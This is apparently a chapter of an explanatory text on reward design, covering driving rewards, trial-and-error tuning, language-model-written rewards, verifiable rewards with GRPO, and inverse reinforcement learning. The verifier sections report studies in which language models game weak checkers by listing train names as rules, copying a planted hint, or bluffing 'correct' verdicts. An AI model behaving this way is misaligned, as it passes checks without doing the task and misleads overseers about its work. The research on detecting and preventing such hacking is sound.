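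It no longer holds if the set of policies is finite. For any intended reward and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in how often they take some action in some state, there is an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the intended reward and isn't indifferent between all of them. The deterministic policies in a finite environment form one such set. But the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists. The proof constructs one by gradually changing the intended reward until two policies tie, so a designer who doesn't know the intended reward can't use this method.

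The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. Under it, a proxy for dishwashing is hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though no learner would find that policy. Two rewards can also be hackable without any training run going wrong. The result means that designers can't rely on the proxy alone for safety. They also have to limit how hard the system optimises it, restrict the policies the system can use, or check the trained policy before using it.

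### Driving has no score

Designers of a self-driving car have no ready-made score to start from, as they did in CoastRunners. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list what a reward for driving would have to measure: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside it. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and residents would weigh these things differently, and the right weights may vary by region. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one reward serves these groups better than another.

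Some comparisons are easy, though. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, studied 10 in detail, and could calculate the relevant returns for 9 of those. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but 7 of the 9 reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher return.

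A reward can pass this test and still accept terrible driving. Suppose a completed trip earns 100, half a trip earns 50, a crash costs 60 and staying parked earns 0. A crash halfway then returns −10, which is correctly worse than parking. But if the car completes a trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, driving is worth

$$100p - 10(1-p),$$

which is above 0 whenever $p$ is more than 1 in 11. The reward favours driving even for a car that crashes on nine trips out of ten. If trips are 10 kilometres long, and the designer wants driving to be worthwhile only above a million kilometres per crash, a trip that ends in a crash has to return about −10 million.

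Knox and colleagues ran this calculation on the published rewards and compared the results with estimates for human drivers in the United States. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still count as acceptable. The comparison is imprecise, though a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, and the calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. One of the nine tasks was also a racing video game, which doesn't need to meet the standards of a real road.

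A learner that still drives badly may respond to a huge crash penalty by not moving at all, which is one possible reason for the mild penalties. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves, or begin training from a policy that already drives reasonably well. With either method, the final reward still states how much risk is acceptable.

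They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded cars for following hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Saving fuel can conflict with safety too, but people care about fuel, so a correctly weighted trade between the two can make the whole trip better. Giving up safety for a lane-keeping reward doesn't gain anything people want.

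Official statistics don't supply the missing score either. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel between disengagements, moments when the self-driving mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A cautious safety driver who frequently takes over makes this figure worse while preventing collisions.

Animals and people don't even have a designer who could write their reward down. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that models of natural behaviour based on reinforcement learning treated the reward as known, when it had to be discovered by investigation. A foraging bee may balance nectar against distance, time and danger, but a biologist doesn't know in advance how much weight each one gets. Russell therefore proposed inferring the reward from observed behaviour.

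### Tuning by trial and error

Designers who have to write a reward by hand usually adjust it until the system behaves well. Mathewson recounts that Sony's team, training an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo, first rewarded progress around the track and penalised leaving the course, hitting a wall or losing traction. The agent learned to follow fast opponents, collecting progress rewards without risking a collision. The team then added a reward for overtaking.

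Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 surveyed practitioners had designed their most recent reward the same way. Knox and colleagues accept this method when a system's behaviour teaches the designers something about what they want, as arguably happened with overtaking. They object to changing the statement of the task just because one learning algorithm learns another version more easily.

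Booth and colleagues tested the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps in each episode as possible without being hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The plain version gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

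The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. They changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the functions again. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.04 to 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Over a whole training run, one reward function kept agents fed for 5,000 to 20,000 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and for 87,000 to 102,000 steps with a factor of 0.8.

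Part of this is expected, because changing the discount factor changes the goal the reward defines. But the agreement was just as poor, at 0.11, when only the learning rate changed, and the learning rate doesn't affect the goal. A reward function tuned for one set-up may therefore be *overfit*, meaning it works well there and badly elsewhere.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train the best agent they could in this world. Participants could choose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, yet 97% of participants added hints to it. 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some placements of food and water.

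One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, although the ranking of situations sounds sensible. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on most steps. One that leaves for the food may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 per step until it gets back. If the food is nine steps away, it has only a 39% chance of arriving before it becomes thirsty. Most participants (83%) set rewards by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

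Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked for at least the easiest placements, 15 had overfit it. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfit if another that the participant had tried earlier did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. That criterion is easy to meet, and the study covers only one toy problem. But a real task has far more than four numbers to get wrong, and usually has no agreed measure that would reveal the mistake.

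### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this tuning. EUREKA, a 2024 system, has a language model write a reward function as a computer program, trains an agent on it, and returns the results so the model can improve the program. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the program into modules, each of which rewards one aspect of the task. It keeps the modules that worked, repairs or deletes others, and returns to an earlier set if a new round goes badly. It weights the modules partly by the language model's judgement and partly by how closely each module's reward tracked the agent's performance during training. On 17 simulated robot tasks, Liu and colleagues report results 25.2% better than strong earlier methods for locomotion and 6.6% better for manipulation.

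A person still has to provide a task description, the simulated environment's code and a *fitness function*, which measures how well a trained agent does the task. The search uses the fitness function to choose which rewards to keep, so the function has to express the intended objective before the search begins.

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) used a language model to write programs that give extra rewards to agents cooperating in the cooking game Overcooked-AI. Their system rejects programs that crash or produce unbounded numbers, trains agents on the rest, and selects among them only by the game's own sparse reward. In all four kitchen layouts, the agents delivered more dishes than agents trained on the game's default reward. Selecting by the game's reward protects against choosing an extra reward that makes agents look busy without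 serving food. However, every candidate trains with the same algorithm and settings, so the winning reward could still be overfit to them.

This works because Overcooked-AI already has a score that measures what the designers want. For driving, a language model could write thousands of candidate rewards, but someone would still have to decide how many crashes a faster journey is worth. If the fitness function were the CoastRunners score, the search would keep the reward that best trained the boat to circle in the lagoon.

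## Do tests and answer checkers give language models a reward as clear as a game score?

Maths exercises and programming problems are closer to Go than to driving, because a program can often tell whether an answer is right. A *verifiable reward* is a reward such a program returns, usually 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with an answer key. For a programming problem, it runs the submitted code on test cases. The name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) comes from Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of these programs' errors.

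The method became prominent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company first trained a version called R1-Zero on maths, coding and logic problems, without giving it human solutions to imitate. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required tags. Nothing rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning. Programs graded all of the about 5.3 million answers that R1-Zero produced during training, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Other teams soon copied the method, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several replications that used the same algorithm with an accuracy reward.

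### One update, step by step

That algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy is the language model itself. For each question, the model writes several answers (16 in DeepSeek's case), and the checker gives each one a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then calculates an *advantage* for each answer, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}.$$

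Finally, the algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep training stable, it caps the size of each change and penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

Suppose the model writes eight programs and two of them pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing program gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. If one of the two passing programs is correct and the other passes only because the tests are weak, both get +1.73.

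A passing answer's advantage is larger when fewer answers pass. If seven of the eight answers pass, each of the seven gets +0.38, but if just one passes, it gets +2.65. This helps the model learn from a rare success on a hard problem. It also means that an answer that exploits a weak test is reinforced most strongly when every legitimate attempt has failed.

If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. With groups of 16, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in 85% of groups. A fixed set of maths problems doesn't adjust to the learner as an opponent in self-play does, so developers have to choose problems of suitable difficulty. Some also discard groups in which every answer got the same reward.

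### What the checker leaves unchecked

A checker's rule can be as clear as the Tromp-Taylor rules for Go, but it usually tests only part of the task. It might check only the last line of a proof, or run a function on three inputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker of final answers does not assess how the model reached them, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

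A checker can reject a correct answer (a *false negative*) or accept a wrong one (a *false positive*). Gupta and Joshi found that the errors of rule-based answer checkers are mostly false negatives. For example, a checker that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In one audit, four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the answer key.

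Test suites tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong code. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker tried tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and for 28.5% of them found a wrong patch that passed the tests. Even a formal proof checker such as Lean can guarantee only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

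Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a case where the checker worked exactly as specified. They gave language models logic puzzles about eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right direction for the trains in the puzzle, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without explaining why they went east.

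To detect this, Helff and colleagues retested each answer on the same puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, sometimes gave lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which did not have this training, never did. GPT-5-mini gave 0 lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. Some lists were worded as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 10_1".

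GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides this training, so comparing them can't establish what caused the lists. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. With the original checker, answers began midway through training to pass that checker more often than they passed the renamed puzzle, and the gap kept growing. With the renamed puzzle as the checker, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak checker caused the behaviour, but only for one type of puzzle.

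The problem was easy to fix once someone had noticed it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing the checker before training to look for such defects. Fuzzing means feeding the checker many generated inputs to see which ones it wrongly accepts. For example, a checker might treat a program's printed output as proof that the program works.

### Random errors and learnable errors

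Many checkers with high error rates still train models well. To see why, suppose a checker accepts each wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects each correct one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the answer looks like. A correct answer then earns $1 - \rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

A checker that accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.7, so correct answers still get more reward on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that such errors mostly slow training down as long as $J$ is above zero. At zero or below, more computing power doesn't help. For the same $J$, accepting wrong answers often did more damage than rejecting correct ones.

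In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) randomly corrupted the rewards of a model learning to write Python. With noise rates of up to 20%, its average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with clean rewards, and at 30% it was within about 2 points. They caution that the true losses could be larger, because the confidence intervals are wide. Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which one model still learned well with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, while another collapsed at 30%. Developers can also correct for the noise during training if they can estimate how often the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) did in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

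A model can learn to trigger a checker's errors if they are consistent, but not if they are random, because nothing in its answers causes random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". The trained model got only 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, it brought too little reward for training to reinforce it. A low overall error rate therefore does little to protect training if the model can learn to trigger the errors.

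### Leaky tests in training

The errors in real test suites are consistent, because a wrong program that passes the tests once will pass them every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how much this matters by training a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public collection. The main analysis was preregistered. In five runs, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task. In five others, it came from a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each run lasted 400 training steps, and everything else was the same.

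Models received 8.37 percentage points more reward during training with the original tests. Yet they scored only 0.20 points lower on tasks that Zhang had kept out of training, and the gap was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Models trained with either version improved by only 2 to 3 points on the held-out MBPP tasks, so there was little improvement for the weak tests to reduce.

Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. Of these, 47.57% were wrong, while many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra ones, so training reinforced only code that might be wrong. But the share of rewards going to programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training. The model already made the same mistakes before training,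 and the wrong programs were too varied to be the result of a single trick.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reports a much worse result on a task designed to have an easy shortcut. A small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits included errors, so copying the hint would pass. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

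A rising reward can hide this because it counts both correct answers and wrong answers that the checker accepts. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the average reward goes up by half, but the share of correct answers falls from 0.30 to 0.18.

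The starting value of $q$ matters because the model learns from its own answers, so wrong answers contribute more to each update when they make up more of the accepted set. In a simpler simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. In the digit task, the researchers first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct and 30% copied the hint, so half of the examples that would be accepted were wrong. The experiment therefore shows how training can amplify an exploit the model has already learned, but it does not measure how often a model would discover one.

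Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can reliably use the training record alone to detect wrong answers that the checker accepted. The record contains questions, answers and the checker's verdicts, and the model's updates depend on nothing else. The record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, so detecting the errors requires another source of information about correctness.

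They tried adding audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. The training algorithm used the results to make wrong answers less likely without reducing the acceptance rate. The model reached 97.2% correctness with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a random quarter of them. Digits are easy to audit, but for a long program or proof, the audit may be the part that takes the most work.

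### When bluffing pays

Right-or-wrong scoring also encourages a model to guess when it isn't sure. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, then "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake, so guessing is never worse and usually better. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p - \lambda(1-p)$, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, if it is more than 75% sure.

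In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) found that training doesn't necessarily produce this careful behaviour. Their model solved about 70% of a set of school maths problems. In one run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, it learned to answer "I don't know" to most problems, including ones it could have solved.

They also studied a task in which the checker can confirm only one of the two possible answers. A model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must also give an input, and it receives a reward of $r$ if the function fails on that input. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the model receives $b$ whenever it says "correct", even if the function is buggy.

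Let $p$ now be the probability that the model's example works. An honest attempt on a buggy program earns $pr$ on average, and a bluff earns $b$. In a group of $n$ answers, of which $k$ are bluffs, the average advantage of a bluff is

$$b - \frac{kb + (n-k)pr}{n} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr).$$

This uses the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training pushes the model towards bluffing if $b$ is greater than $pr$, and towards honest attempts if it is smaller. If a model's examples work 73.5% of the time, the reward for a working example must be more than 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked verdict for training to favour honest attempts.

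Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold on code, on the maths problems and on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. No run with $pr$ above $b$ ended in collapse, which they defined as giving the honest response in at most 20% of the relevant cases. Below the threshold, some runs on the logic puzzles still recovered, because the model got better at making valid attempts before it stopped making them. To check this explanation, they ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. The average reward for an honest attempt was the same at the start under both methods, but it rose as the model improved only with the real checker. They compared nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold. All nine runs with random rewards collapsed, while five of the nine with the checker were at least 60% honest at the end,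 most of them after a steep early fall.

Raising the reward for finding bugs can also train models to report bugs that aren't there. When $pr$ was three times $b$, the share of correct programs that one code model called correct fell from 80% to 45%, and another model's share fell from 74% to 52%.

On the logic puzzles, the collapsed models still contained information about the right verdict. A simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still separate the two kinds of puzzle afterwards. The models were small, and the researchers deliberately rewarded unproved verdicts. The usual division by the standard deviation would also move the threshold. However, the same incentive exists wherever a model is rewarded for answering "no problem found" and the checker can miss problems.

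### Why developers use checkers, and where they can't

Despite these faults, checkers have advantages over the main alternative, a trained model that scores answers. They take little computing power to run and need no human ratings. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek avoided learned scorers for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during long training runs, and because retraining the scorers takes a lot of computing power. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on a set of maths problems in which a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model doing the same job had a false-negative rate of 16.2% and a false-positive rate of 33.6%. False positives are the errors a model can learn to exploit, so the comparison favours the rule-based checker, at least for maths.

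Some checkers are too slow for extensive training. A program can score a finished game of Go almost instantly, but testing a change to a large piece of software can take a long time. DeepSeek gave this as the reason it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering.

Many other tasks have no checker. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways of verifying a scientific claim, placing formal proofs at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. Human judgement and the opinion of another model are near the bottom, but they are often the only ways to judge whether an idea is new or a manuscript is good. Essays, advice and everyday conversation have no answer key either. For general requests of this kind, DeepSeek trained reward models on comparisons between answers and on safety labels. It used the preference-based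 rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

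## How can a reward be inferred from behaviour?

When nobody can write a reward down and no program can check the result, some people may still do the task well. A taxi driver picks good routes but probably couldn't say how many seconds a left turn adds. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from such behaviour and looks for a reward function that explains it.

An IRL method takes as input an environment without a reward and a record of what a *demonstrator*, the person or system being observed, did in it. The environment consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and the discount factor. The method also needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how the demonstrator's reward produces their behaviour, because without one the behaviour would be no evidence about the reward. The simplest behavioural model is that the demonstrator always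 acts optimally.

### Why not just copy the behaviour?

*Behavioural cloning* skips the reward and trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It takes little computing power, but its errors compound, as Brown explains in *Inverse RL and Reward Learning*, a university lecture. A small mistake can put the system in a state the demonstrator never entered, where it has no example to follow. A policy that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. A system that knows the reward can work out what to do from any state.

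A reward also still applies when the environment changes. Suppose a demonstrator in the corridor always walks right from cell 1, towards the exit that gives a reward of 3. If a builder moves that exit to cell 13, reaching it takes twelve steps and the return is only $0.9^{11} \times 3 = 0.94$, so the left exit, whose reward is 1, is now better. A clone would keep walking right, while a system that had inferred the rewards would turn left. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to IRL, quotes Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

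Sometimes the researcher wants to know the reward itself, as with the foraging bee. A lecture from McGill (2024) gives birdsong as another example.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can need far more computation than behavioural cloning. A basic IRL algorithm starts with a candidate reward, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy for it, compares that policy with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward, and repeats. Each round can take as much computation as training an agent from scratch.

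### Rewards that make the demonstrator optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed an optimal demonstrator and worked out which rewards fit. Label the actions so that the demonstrator takes action $a_1$ in every state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities that action $a$ leads from one state to another. The demonstrator's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

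$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The second half of this expression is the list of state values. Under the demonstrator's policy, the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, the demonstrator's action leads to next states that are at least as valuable on average as those from any other action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition this way from the standard definition of an optimal policy.

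In the corridor, suppose only the exits can have rewards, $L$ on the left and $R$ on the right, and the demonstrator always walks right. In cell 1, going right is worth $0.81R$ and going left is worth $L$, so the condition requires $0.81R \ge L$. In cells 2 and 3, it requires only that $R$ isn't negative. The true rewards, $L = 1$ and $R = 3$, satisfy both requirements, but so do $L = -3$ and $R = 3$. A reward of 0 everywhere also satisfies them, and it fits any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal.

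Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the reward functions that fit the demonstrator's behaviour. They preferred those that make the demonstrator's action much better than the next best action, with a cap on the size of each reward. They also preferred small rewards, so they subtracted a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of reward, positive or negative, which tends to leave only a few states with any reward. Linear programming can find the best choice efficiently.

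The margins in cells 1, 2 and 3 are $0.81R - L$, $0.171R$ and $0.19R$, which add up to $1.171R - L$. With a cap of 3 and no penalty, the program returns $R = 3$ and $L = -3$. With a penalty of 1.1, it returns $R = 3$ and $L = 0$, and with any penalty above 1.171 it returns 0 for both. No setting returns the true left reward of 1, because it can't be determined from a demonstrator who always walks right.

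This program needs the demonstrator's whole policy, but usually only recordings of some trips are available. Ng and Russell's version for recordings describes each state by a few *features*, such as a car's speed, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. As The Gradient describes it, the algorithm starts with a random policy and looks for weights that make the demonstrator's return exceed that policy's by as much as possible. It then finds a good policy for those weights, adds it to the policies the demonstrator must outperform, and repeats.

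### Matching the demonstrator's results

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do about as well as the demonstrator without finding the true reward. They also assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. A policy's *feature expectations* are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

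$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right].$$

The policy's return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return for any weights. A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations therefore does as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, even without access to that reward. An approximate match gives a similar return. For example, if the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1 and each feature expectation is within 0.05 of the demonstrator's, the returns differ by at most 0.05.

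The guarantee depends on the list of features. If a driver slows down for cyclists but the list has no feature for them, a learner can match the driver on every listed feature and still pass cyclists too fast.

Matching also limits the learner to the demonstrator's level. Brown describes a later method that avoids this limit by using demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The method infers a reward that explains the ranking, and this reward can evaluate behaviour that is better than any of the demonstrations. In an Atari driving game, the best of 12 ranked demonstrations scored 84, and an agent trained on the inferred reward scored 520.

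Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many policies can have the same feature expectations. Suppose three parallel streets have the same length, speed limit and number of lanes. A learner that always takes the first street matches the feature expectations of a driver who uses all three, but it predicts that driver's choices badly. If the demonstrator's choices are imperfect, the learner may also have to mix several policies. For example, no policy that picks a fixed action in each cell matches a demonstrator who takes the corridor's right exit on three trips out of four.

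### Keeping several rewards in play

One mistake by the demonstrator can distort the reward inferred by a method that assumes optimal behaviour. If the demonstrator goes right from cell 1 twice and left once, both actions must be optimal there, which requires $0.81R$ to equal $L$ exactly. A more natural explanation is that the demonstrator prefers the right exit and went left by mistake.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for mistakes and calculate how probable each reward is, given the demonstrations. They assume a *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator, who chooses better actions more often but not always. Let $Q^*_R(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, if the reward is $R$. The demonstrator takes action $a$ with probability

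$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}.$$

The coefficient $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At 0, the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows they approach perfect optimality. Bayes' rule then combines these probabilities with a *prior*, $P(R)$, which describes how plausible each reward was before anyone saw the demonstrations $D$:

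$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about the rewards in the corridor. Under hypothesis A, the right exit gives a reward of 3 and the left exit gives 1. Under hypothesis B, these rewards are swapped. To keep the calculation short, treat the demonstrator's behaviour as a single choice between the two direct routes from cell 1, with $\beta = 1$.

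| Hypothesis | Return for going right | Return for going left | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.43 | 1 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.81 | 3 | 0.10 |

The first probability is $e^{2.43}/(e^{2.43} + e^{1}) = 0.81$, and the second is calculated the same way. If A and B are equally likely at the start and the demonstrator goes right, the probability of A rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.10) = 0.89. If the demonstrator goes right again, it rises to 0.98. If the demonstrator then goes left, it drops only to 0.93, so a single mistake no longer rules out the correct answer.

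The coefficient $\beta$ determines how much each observation counts. One trip to the right raises the probability of A from 0.50 to only 0.55 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but to above 0.9999 when $\beta$ is 5. Someone has to choose or estimate $\beta$, and if the value assumes the demonstrator is more reliable than they are, the learner will draw overconfident conclusions.

Real problems have far too many possible rewards to list in a table. The usual solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that moves from one possible reward to another by making small random changes. It accepts changes that make the demonstrations more probable under the prior and the behavioural model, and sometimes accepts changes that make them less probable. Over a long run, it visits each region of rewards in proportion to its probability. The method is slow because each step may require solving the environment again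 for the new reward.

A Bayesian learner can measure its own uncertainty and use it to decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. Brown reports a test in a simple grid world, where the learner stopped once it was confident that its regret was below 10% on a normalised scale. It needed 17 demonstrations, while a general guarantee based on Abbeel and Ng's analysis would have required 1.6 million. The comparison makes the Bayesian method look somewhat better than it is, because the general guarantee has to cover the worst case, while 17 demonstrations are enough only if the behavioural model is about right.

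The Boltzmann formula also applies to evidence other than demonstrations. Brown treats each piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the person is exponentially more likely to choose better options. The options for a demonstration are all the trajectories the person could have followed, and the options for a comparison are the two trajectories being compared. When someone presses a robot's emergency stop, the options are the moments at which they could have pressed it, so the timing is evidence about when the robot's behaviour became bad.

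### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues also replaced perfect optimality with probabilities, but assigned them to whole paths instead of single actions. They kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learner match the demonstrator's average features, and chose the probability distribution with the highest *entropy* among those that meet it. This is the distribution that spreads probability most evenly over paths. Each of the three identical streets then gets a probability of one third, because no feature distinguishes them.

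Let $f_\zeta$ be the feature totals of a path $\zeta$. Maximising the entropy $-\sum P(\zeta) \log P(\zeta)$ while holding the average features fixed is a standard calculus problem, with one multiplier $\theta_k$ for each feature. Setting the derivative with respect to $P(\zeta)$ to zero makes $\log P(\zeta)$ equal to $\theta \cdot f_\zeta$ plus a constant, so

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

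where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}$ over all paths. The multipliers turn out to be the reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path with a higher reward is exponentially more likely. This form is exact when actions have predictable results. For environments that involve chance, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

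To learn the weights, the algorithm repeatedly compares the demonstrator's average features with those that the current weights predict, and changes each weight in proportion to the difference. In a predictable environment, this search can't get stuck at a second-best answer. The demonstrator in the earlier example goes right on three trips out of four. If we again consider only the two direct routes, the model with all weights at zero predicts that half the trips go right. The updates raise the reward for the right exit and lower it for the left until the prediction reaches 75%, at which point the right route's reward is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ higher than the left's.

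The maximum-entropy model scores whole paths, which fixes a flaw in the Bayesian method's action-by-action formula. Suppose a driver can take route 3 straight to the destination or turn onto a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2, and all three routes are equally good. Under the action-by-action formula with a coefficient of 1, the driver chooses evenly at each junction, so route 3 has a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. If routes 1 and 2 each have a return of 1.3 and route 3 has a return of 1.0, route 3 is the worst route but still the most likely, at 43%. Under the maximum-entropy model, its probability is 27%, and the others are 36% each.

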